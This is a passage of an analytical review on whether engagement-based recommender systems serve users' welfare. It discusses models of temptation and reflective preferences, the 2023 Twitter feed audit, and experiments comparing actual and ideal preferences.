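The table gives only the reflective self's utilities. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective self's as the person's actual ones, and their results depend on that choice. At $p = 0.8$ the user sees four items after the reflective self has had enough, and the model assigns them no value. If the pleasure of watching each one is worth 0.5, the visit is worth 3 instead of 1. If the pleasure is worth more than 1 per item, it exceeds the value of the time spent, and the longer session is better.

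The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict is the clearest case for siding with the reflective self. This person takes a drug while wishing not to act on the desire for it. The addict is unwilling because of a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026) connects the example with experimental evidence of self-control problems on smartphones. A viewer who thinks the videos are a waste of time and would rather the platform stopped recommending them also has a meta-preference.

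But the reflective self can be wrong about the facts. $W$ is what it thinks the time would be worth elsewhere. Someone who regrets an hour of videos because they could have gone running might have spent the hour on another app instead. If the true value of the alternative was 0.5 and not 1, the visit at $p = 0.8$ was worth 5.5. People may also say they want less entertainment because they think they ought to. And critics of "preference purification" doubt that people have a consistent reflective self.

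The assumption is most plausible when a person's judgements agree over time, as when someone plans to stop watching at ten, is annoyed to be still watching at midnight, and regrets it the next morning. It is weaker when the only evidence is a resolution that the person never keeps and doesn't regret breaking.

### Return visits as evidence of value

In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits might reveal something that session length hides. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop this idea at Meta. They allow for impulsive returns as well, such as picking up the phone without thinking, and try to separate the two by how long a visit's influence lasts. The rate at which a user arrives at time $t$ is

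$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left(\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is a background rate, and each earlier visit, at time $t'$, adds an impulsive boost (subscript 1) and a reflective boost (subscript 2) to the rate. $\alpha$ is the average number of further visits that a boost triggers, which depends on what the user saw, and $\beta$ is how fast the boost fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the impulsive boost fades faster. In their main simulations $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, so after one unit of time about 2 per cent of the impulsive boost remains and 37 per cent of the reflective one. If a user's visits stay frequent long after an evening of history documentaries, but only briefly after an evening of celebrity gossip, the method assigns more value to the documentaries.

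They prove that enough data can separate the two influences if they fade at different rates. In simulations, recommendations based on the recovered reflective tastes achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes, which stood in for engagement, achieved about half that utility even when the tastes conflicted only slightly.

The method requires a lot of data. One experiment used more than a million visits by a single simulated user. A person who opens an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from similar users. The proof also requires that what people see does not depend on when they visited before. A recommender that updates itself after each visit could easily violate this condition.

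A more basic problem is that the method treats whatever has a lasting effect as valuable. A habit can last for years without doing the person any good, and the paper does not model long-term addiction. Agarwal and colleagues expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, and cite evidence that satisfaction is associated with long-term retention. But they warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that with content so moreish that the impulsive boost keeps bringing people back. Even a reflective decision to return shows only that a visit is worth more than staying away. In the table, the user returns both at $p = 0$, where a visit is worth 5, and at $p = 0.8$, where it is worth 1.

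Companies that want people to return also find it hard to learn from return visits directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes the data as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation, so it looks for behaviour within a session that predicts later activity. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained good predictors once the analysis controlled for how much each person had been shown, but several shallower signals changed from positive to negative. This method may well be better than counting clicks, but it optimizes for long-term engagement and again learns from behaviour within sessions.

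Survey answers offer a possible cross-check. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), several platforms reported that predictions from at least one of their models of users' survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such correlation, and the result depended on the wording and on how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

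### Temptation and what else the user might do

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item they pick, which suits Netflix or YouTube better than a social feed. Each item has some enrichment, meaning the value the user really wants from it, and some temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user picks whatever has the highest choice score:

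$$\text{choice score} = \lambda \times \text{enrichment} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{temptation}$$

The options include whatever the user could do off the platform. In the table, $\lambda$ is 0.25, a typical value in the paper's simulations, and the other numbers are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 6 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
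| Online gambling | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because they will gamble anyway. Recommending the popular science show gets them to watch it instead of gambling, which gives them 4. Also recommending the cat video cuts that to 1. In a model without temptation, an extra recommendation can't do harm, because the user can ignore it.

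For a student who would otherwise be revising, the best of the three recommendations is the documentary, because the student will turn it down and go back to work. A platform that tried to maximise the enrichment of what people watch there would never make that choice. Anwar and colleagues' method picks the item that gives the user the most enrichment on average, counting the times when the user does something else instead. The platform has to know roughly how valuable those other activities are, and Anwar and colleagues suggest finding out with short surveys.

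To tell enrichment from temptation, they also assume that people give more weight to enrichment when rating an item than when choosing one, because rating involves more reflection. Some evidence supports this. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found in 2009 that DVD rental customers did not watch films in the order they had queued them. But the number displayed beside a rating also influences it, and more reflection does not obviously prevent that.

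In simulations, the method beat rankings based on ratings, clicks, enrichment or temptation alone. Anwar and colleagues also tested it on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens does not record which films people were offered, so they had to simulate the choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment only. The test therefore shows that the method works on real films if the model of temptation is true, but it cannot show whether the model is true.

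Anwar and colleagues deny that their system is paternalistic, since it serves one of the user's own selves. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that people would always choose theirs. This experiment would be informative, but people are probably at their most reflective when setting up an account, so their choice might not show what they would want late at night.

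### How far ahead a user must look to steer the system

Perhaps users could solve the problem themselves by refusing to engage with what they don't want. Shirali (2025) works out what that would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long, while the algorithm maximises engagement. One kind of item is tempting and gives the user a reward of $r_a$. Another kind gives a larger reward, $r_b$, but holds people for less time. Other users like the tempting kind, so the algorithm offers it by default.

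A user who wants the rewarding kind has to turn down the tempting one, and so loses $r_a$ now in return for better recommendations later. When the user's own group is too small to change the default more cheaply, this is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much the user values a reward in the next interaction relative to one now. The left-hand side is roughly the number of interactions that the user takes into account. If $r_b = 10$ and $r_a = 8$, refusing costs 8 now and gains 2 each time afterwards, so the user must look more than five interactions ahead. If $r_a = 9$ the threshold is ten. The better the tempting item is, the more patience it takes to get rid of it.

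A button for expressing disinterest lowers the threshold, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because users can show what they want without refusing the tempting item every time. Suppose $r_a = 8$, users spend twice as long on the tempting item as on the rewarding one, and pressing the button lowers a user's utility by 0.5. The threshold then falls from 5 to 3.25.

Shirali's result is optimistic in assuming that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm correctly interprets their behaviour. Even under these assumptions, people who do not look far enough ahead keep accepting the tempting item, and they probably include many of those with the weakest self-control. They also spend longer on each tempting item than they would on the kind they prefer, so a platform that used engagement as its welfare target would count them among its most satisfied users.

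## The 2023 Twitter audit: what users clicked and what they said they wanted

The models in the last section explain how engagement and welfare could diverge, but not whether they do on a real platform. One way to find out is to show people the posts a platform picked for them and ask whether they want posts like these. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

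### How the audit worked

The participants were 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reading the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. These tweets are the start of a reverse-chronological feed, which orders posts from followed accounts by time rather than by predicted behaviour.

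Comparing the two feeds separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow, but it doesn't show whether the ranking serves users. Someone might want to see the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. So the researchers also asked users about every tweet.

Participants saw the tweets from both feeds mixed in random order, with duplicates shown only once. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. For each tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about people on the left and the right. Finally, they answered yes, indifferent or no to whether they "want to be shown tweets like" it when they use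 Twitter.

The order of the questions matters if people construct preferences while answering. Just before participants said whether they wanted a political tweet, they had to think about how hostile it was, which people rarely do while scrolling through a feed. The same questions followed tweets from both feeds, but if they drew more attention to hostility, they would have lowered the ratings of whichever feed was more hostile.

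Fatigue is a smaller worry. Each survey took about half an hour, and people could take up to four. Milli and colleagues discarded surveys in which people failed attention checks, which left 1,730. They showed the tweets in random order, so tired answers should have added noise to the ratings of both feeds instead of favouring one.

### Angrier tweets that people wanted about as much

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. (The unit is the standard deviation of participants' average scores for their chronological feeds.) Among political tweets, 62 per cent in the ranked feed expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Readers also felt angrier reading the ranked feed, by 0.27 standard deviations, but slightly happier too,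 by 0.12.

People wanted the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The percentages are easier to picture:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

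These are small differences. Even in the ranked feed, most political tweets were ones people said they wanted.

The reason people wanted the ranked political tweets less is unclear. Milli and colleagues point to anger and hostility, and cite a survey in which Americans said that platforms amplify such content but should not. But the ranking also changed whose tweets people saw. About 77 per cent of participants leaned left, and in their feeds the ranking raised the share of political tweets that leaned right from 8 to 16 per cent. If they rejected most of those extra tweets, that alone could explain much of the rise in "no" answers. A yes-or-no question doesn't show whether people rejected a tweet because it was hostile or because it came from the other side.

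Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. A company that used time spent as its welfare target would conclude that ranking made users considerably better off, even though their stated preferences showed almost no benefit overall and a loss for political tweets.

The audit did not record participants' behavior, so it can't show that anyone lingered on a tweet they later said they didn't want. It also can't show whether behavior or stated preferences are closer to welfare. A person may be glad to have read a war report they would not have asked for, and may ask for insults that do them no good.

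### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no) and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from any tweet expressing hostility to the other political side. This analysis was exploratory, not preregistered. The table gives differences, in standard deviations, from the chronological feed.

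| | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Readers' happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Stated preference | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

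A ranking that used everyone's actual answers to choose from the same tweets raised stated preference by 1.11 standard deviations (bottom row). Ranking by engagement achieved about 6 per cent of that gain. A real platform could not close the whole gap, because it has to predict the answers and would sometimes be wrong.

The stated-preference feed was less hostile mostly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. A left-leaning reader, for example, might say no to a tweet calling Democrats liars and yes to one calling Republicans liars. A feed built from these answers would keep only the attack on Republicans. Something similar happened in the simulation, where 33 per cent of political tweets in the stated-preference feed attacked the other side, against 34 per cent in the engagement feed. The fall in partisanship also came mainly from removing tweets by the reader's opponents.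 Compared with ranking by engagement, the new feed made no statistically significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

In the variant, only 17 per cent of political tweets attacked the other side, and people wanted the feed just as much. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted scored 0.5, still above any tweet the reader was indifferent to, so the deduction only changed the order among tweets with the same answer. A typical reader was asked about roughly 18 different tweets and said yes to nearly two thirds of them, which gave about eleven wanted tweets for ten places.

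The three-point scale may hide some loss to users under the variant. Someone who answers yes to both a friend's joke and a sharp attack on a politician may still prefer the attack, which a finer scale might have shown. Still, the variant suggests that a platform could reduce a harm to other people without giving users much less of what they ask for. Rankings with explicit social aims extend this idea.

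The simulation could only choose among tweets that Twitter had selected or that were new. Milli and colleagues note that people might welcome civil tweets from their opponents, but that the pool of twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, may have contained few of these. With the same answers from users, a platform choosing from thousands of tweets could get quite different results.

### In-groups on Facebook

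An earlier study of Facebook, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), found that what people said they wanted was less biased towards their own group than what the platform showed them. The paper argues that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from quick behaviour picks up biases that its users would not endorse.

They first tested this in the laboratory. In one experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers had randomly assigned to suggest a race and gender. People were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger belonged to their own group when they had plenty of time, and 3.1 points more likely when they were in a hurry. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant preference for their own group in either condition, so the evidence on human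 choices is mixed. In both experiments, though, an algorithm trained on the hurried choices favoured own-group recommendations more than one trained on the unhurried choices.

In the Facebook audit, 662 users in the United States shared their screens with an interviewer and looked at the first 60 items in their News Feed. They rated each post from a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. Agan and colleagues also compared Hindus and Muslims in a sample of 200 in India and found a difference of 1.11 places.

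Agan and colleagues found no such difference in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, and a separate survey suggested that people choose friends more carefully than they react to posts. They acknowledge that the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7 per cent of the ten posts users most wanted, 50.5 per cent of the first ten Facebook showed them and 59.9 per cent of the last ten they interacted with. A feed built from stated preferences would therefore have contained more posts from other groups. In the Twitter simulation, a feed built this way contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

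Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be a considered preference. People who would be unhappy to learn that they ignore friends of another race may be content to ignore the other party. If so, asking people to reflect would weaken their racial bias but not their political bias.

Another possible explanation is that people hide racial preferences from interviewers but see no need to hide political ones. Agan and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, though people can also give acceptable answers out of habit.

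The two studies also defined groups differently. On Facebook, the group depended on who posted, and a friend's wedding photograph is much the same kind of post whatever the friend's race. On Twitter, the group depended on the political leaning of the tweet itself, so users could reject a tweet because they disagreed with it, whoever wrote it. Asking the same people about both kinds of group on one platform would help to separate these explanations.

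If people are hiding their racial preferences, their answers are poor evidence of what they want. But if they sincerely prefer their own political side, even on reflection, their answers may be good evidence of their own welfare, and the remaining objection is about the effects on everyone else.

Agan and colleagues propose using a few survey answers to correct behavioural data. The platform would learn which kinds of post people engage with more than they say they want, and rank those posts lower for everyone. It would not need to know anyone's race or religion, but it would have to assume that the survey answers are unbiased. For political content, the Twitter results suggest that this correction could make the ranking favour each user's own side more.

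### Young adults and the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, are more optimistic about political balance. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage more with such posts while scrolling.

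We can't tell from this result how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded the four who didn't. The final sample was 20 people. They also defined a gap broadly, as engaging with low-quality news and then giving that kind of content one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin barely counts as rejecting the content.

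In the interviews, participants built a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They chose from 15 real Facebook posts and then compared their feed with the same posts ranked by total engagement. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues conclude that following stated preferences does not necessarily create echo chambers.

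That seems too strong a conclusion from this task. The researchers had included posts from both sides in the pool, and the participants were choosing for somebody else. A person can sincerely think that an undecided 18-year-old should read both sides and still say they don't want to see the next tweet from the other party. What a feed should ideally contain and what someone wants to see are different questions, and the answers may well differ most on politics.

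### What has changed since February 2023

The audit covers 17 days of an unusual month. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked feeds, or in about one in twelve of the ranked tweets, and 151 times in their chronological feeds. The news site Platformer reported at the time that engineers had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of what participants judged was the result of that boost rather than of engagement ranking.

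The ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed. People often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write posts that it ranks highly. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, so the audit probably understates the total effect of ranking by engagement. People's stated preferences may also have changed after years of using the ranked feed.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar conflict with a different measure. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024, asked the users about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and had a language model label the values that each post expressed. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.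 Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

A person's values are only indirect evidence of what they want to read, since someone who cares about nature may not always want to read about it. But the study helps to explain which kinds of engagement conflict with what people say. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so a user who argued with posts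 they disliked could see more of them. Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is also thin, since only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8 per cent) were replies.

In this study, likes indicated what people valued better than replies did, even though writing a reply takes more thought than liking a tweet. This is a problem for the idea that deliberate actions are better evidence of preferences than automatic ones.

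By August 2026, X had reduced the weight of a reply from 27 times that of a like to ten times. According to Mick, later code gives posts written to attract replies no credit for the replies they are likely to get, but he could not confirm that X had turned this rule on. He also calculates that one predicted "not interested" tap now cancels nearly 79 predicted likes, which gives a stated preference far more influence on the score, at least where the model can predict it.

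In October 2026 Musk announced that X was working on models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported. Ranking posts more by reading and less by replies might stop arguments from pushing unwanted posts up the feed. But people also finish reading things that annoy them, and Twitter's ranked feed had already done well on time spent even though its users barely preferred it.

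## Recommending what people would ideally want to read

The Twitter audit asked people whether they wanted to be shown tweets like the one in front of them. A person can answer that question in two ways, based on what they are drawn to or on what they would like to want, which is their ideal preference. For example, someone may want to read about a celebrity's secret child but wish they preferred to read about pensions. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for actual preferences and another for ideal preferences, and compared them in a preregistered experiment.

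### Two targets that differ by one word

In the training study, 898 people looked at 52 posts of news articles from a social media platform. For each one, they answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also rated how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later.

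The researchers set aside ten of the articles as possible recommendations, choosing them for the size of the gap between the two answers. For each one, they trained two random forests, one per question. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of tests, such as whether they rated some other article above 60. The only inputs were the read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles, so the researchers could estimate a new person's actual and ideal preferences without asking about either.

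The predictions were typically off by about 30 points out of 100. Still, the article a model ranked first was among the person's true top three at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random pick.

In the main study, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the ten they had not seen. The recommendation was the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. People judged the recommendation and the company behind it, then chose between reading that article and letting the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the later questions would not compare only the people keen enough to read it.

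The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the actual and ideal groups for whom the two models picked different articles. If the three groups were about equal in size, the models picked the same article for roughly four in ten people. They would presumably agree more often if the articles had not been selected for large gaps.

### What people gained and lost

The table gives the results for those 2,504 people, on 7-point scales unless marked otherwise. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming two groups of equal size.

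| | Actual | Ideal | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.25 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
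| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |
| Would pay per month | \$1.84 | \$2.19 | 0.10 |

The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the actual model's recommendations more but felt better off after the ideal model's. Both sets of recommendations did better than random articles on every measure, so people benefited from the actual model too.

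Ten of the eleven preregistered predictions held. The other, that people given actual recommendations would be more likely to read similar articles in future, failed. Among people who had chosen the recommended article, there was no difference. Among those who had turned it down but had to read it anyway, the ideal group was slightly more interested in similar articles, by 0.27 points. But more people turned down the ideal articles than the actual ones, so the two groups who refused are not alike, and we can't conclude that having to read an ideal article makes people like such articles more.

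The choice deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Sixty per cent of the ideal group preferred a random draw to an article they rated, on average, as a fairly helpful recommendation.

Both targets in this experiment are stated preferences. The same people answered both questions about the same articles on the same scale, but their answers led to different recommendations with different effects. A company that decides to "use stated preferences" therefore hasn't yet chosen a welfare target. Actual preferences, as measured here, also differ from engagement, although Khambatta and colleagues treat them as the kind of preference that platforms serve now. Nobody in the training study clicked on anything, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence of how either target would compare with a feed trained on clicks.

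The comparison also favored the ideal target more than it appears to. Among people in the training study for whom the models disagreed, the ideal model's pick beat the actual model's pick by 14.8 points on the ideal question (65.1 to 50.3), while the actual model's pick won by only 4.4 points on the actual question (56.5 to 52.1). A recommender that was better at finding what people actually want might have won by more on enjoyment, and perhaps lost by less on other measures.

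### Better off, or a better answer?

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Random assignment removes it if both groups exaggerate equally, but here the groups read different kinds of article. Whatever they felt, people who had just read about saving for retirement had a reason to say the time was well spent, and people who had just read about a paternity scandal had a reason to deny it. The bias could also have entered earlier, if the word "ideally" led people in the training study to describe an admirable reader instead of themselves.

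The results give some reason to think the bias was not overwhelming, since people admitted enjoying the worthier articles less and most openly declined to read one. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the same bias by having participants choose for a fictional reader.

Experimenter demand is a different problem, in which participants guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published studies with more than 12,000 online respondents and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, induced demand in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds on its effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter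 Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact of experimenter demand is limited.

A demand effect of 0.13 could explain the results on payment and future use, but not the 0.37 on feeling better off. Participants in the main study would also have struggled to guess the hypothesis, since each saw only one recommendation and nobody asked them what they actually or ideally wanted. Demand is therefore probably not the main worry, but this evidence doesn't rule out social desirability, which Mummolo and Peterson treat as a separate bias.

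A harder problem is that the outcome questions resemble the training targets. "Would I ideally want to read this?" and "Did reading this make me better off?" both call for a considered judgment of an article, while wanting to read something now is closer to expecting to enjoy it. Each recommender did better than the other on the questions most like the one it was trained on. Different people answered the training and outcome questions, which rules out individuals trying to be consistent, but a shared view of which articles are good for readers would produce the same pattern.

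The gap between the groups barely changed after people read the articles, which adds to this suspicion. Before reading, people rated how much the recommendation would make them better off, and the ideal group's ratings were 0.69 points higher (4.06 against 3.37). After reading, the gap was 0.71. Either people can tell very accurately from a post how much an article will benefit them, or they were judging the kind of article both times. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure an outcome other than people's own ratings, such as whether readers of the finance tips saved more money.

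Most of what the ideal recommender achieved might have been possible for an editor with good taste and no data. By the models' accuracy figures, giving everyone in the training study the single article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65.1 on the ideal question, compared with 68.3 for the personalised picks. So people's ideals were largely shared, at least across these ten articles. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that algorithms should nudge people towards their own unique ideals, but no group in the main study received the common favourite, so we can't tell how much personalisation contributed.

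### One article that everyone had to read

On a real platform, people skip what doesn't appeal to them. Suppose that a score of 1 on the 7-point scale means no benefit, that someone who skips an article gets nothing from it, and that the people who choose an article benefit as much as the average reader. Then an ideal recommendation yields $0.40 \times (3.91 - 1) = 1.16$ points on average and an actual recommendation yields $0.52 \times (3.20 - 1) = 1.14$, so the advantage of ideal recommendations almost disappears.

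This illustrates how much the result may depend on everyone having to read. It is only an illustration, because the participants chose between two articles, not between reading and leaving. What people do after skipping an article also matters, as in Anwar and colleagues' model of temptation.

The experiment also can't show what happens after the first article. A month of pension advice might leave people better informed, or it might make them close the app. The payment question doesn't settle this either, because it was hypothetical, almost half of the people in a pilot study had answered zero, and the researchers capped answers at \$15 a month so that a few very high ones would not dominate the average.

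### Should the ideal win?

Even if people's ideal preferences could be measured perfectly, they might not be the right basis for choosing what people see. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents this dispute as a dialogue between fictional technology executives. One proposes that users rate their past activities by how well these match their ideal self. A libertarian colleague replies that people sometimes just want to indulge, and that it is disrespectful to override their present desires in favor of ideal ones inferred by a company. The company's ethicist distrusts regret as a guide because a person who regrets one choice might have regretted the alternative even more.

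People may also form an ideal only when someone asks about it. *Recommended Selves* describes an unhappy lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Her answer is constructed, yet it seems a better guide to her life than the fact that she keeps going to work, which is a fair reason not to dismiss every constructed preference. But the example may lend less support to slider ratings, because the lawyer thought about her answer afterwards, while a participant who moves a slider 52 times has only a few seconds for each article.

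In *Human bias in algorithm design*, a commentary from the same year as the experiment, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues agree that behaviour is a poor guide to what people would rationally prefer. They describe algorithms as learning people's "wants", which are immediately rewarding, at the expense of their "shoulds", whose benefits come later. But they argue that "fully replacing user behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution", because people often can't explain their preferences. People know the result of an intuitive decision, such as that these nachos are better than those, but not how they reached it.

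This argument applies most strongly against asking people to describe their tastes in general terms. Khambatta and colleagues only asked people to rate articles one at a time, without explaining their answers. Another of the commentary's examples is a bigger problem for their approach. A person may value learning about the economy but feel that sports news is all they can handle after work. If they rate an article on inflation 90 out of 100 on the ideal question, the rating may be sincere but still be the wrong basis for recommending what to read after work.

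Morewedge and colleagues suggest mixing stated and revealed preferences, and there is good evidence that this improves prediction. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied members of the film site MovieLens who had guessed how they would rate films they had not seen. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the machine predictions cut the mean squared error by 26 per cent. Self-reports evidently contain information that behavioural data lack, although the result rests on 551 guesses by 277 people, and members ignored 98.8 per cent of the prompts.

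Mixing is harder when the aim is welfare. Chen and colleagues could let the later ratings decide how much weight each source should get. No later event plays that role for actual and ideal preferences. Suppose a platform scores each article as

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{ideal} + (1-w) \times \text{actual}$$

With the average ratings from the training study, the ideal model's pick scores higher whenever $w$ is above about 0.23. A platform that gave the two preferences equal weight would recommend the finance tips, and one that gave ideals a weight of 0.2 would recommend the scandal. The survey answers don't determine what $w$ should be, so somebody has to choose it. Companies have a commercial reason to keep it low, at least in the short run. In a 2024 article that Insights@Questrom republished, Morewedge warned that tuning algorithms entirely towards "shoulds" could kill demand.

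### Tests outside the laboratory

The experiment is more than three years old, and the field studies closest to it test something slightly different. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of 606 American YouTube users were trying to change how they used the site or planned to start within a month. About a third of the goals people described were to watch less, and about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies. So ideal preferences about content are common, and a time limit doesn't address them.

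Forty-six people who wanted to change then used three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened with recommendations, one opened with a search box, and one let them switch between the two. The switchable version generally gave people a greater sense of control, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals. Satisfaction and ideals did not diverge as enjoyment and ideals had in the article experiment, possibly because people could decide when to be serious. However, the app changed the opening page but not the recommender's objective.

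*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to changing the target. Its researchers surveyed people's values and used their answers to reorder posts from their "For You" feeds. But values are another stated target and can conflict with the others.

In the largest relevant experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months, testing five designs meant to benefit society. One design added posts from credible news organisations on topics suited to each user, the sort of content many people say they ideally want. Users in that group reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations, and knew no more about the news. Across all five designs, well-being did not change. The researchers decided which articles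 were worthwhile without asking users what they would ideally read, so the experiment did not directly test whether users benefit from seeing what they would ideally choose. Still, the results make it risky to assume that better content will improve users' experience.

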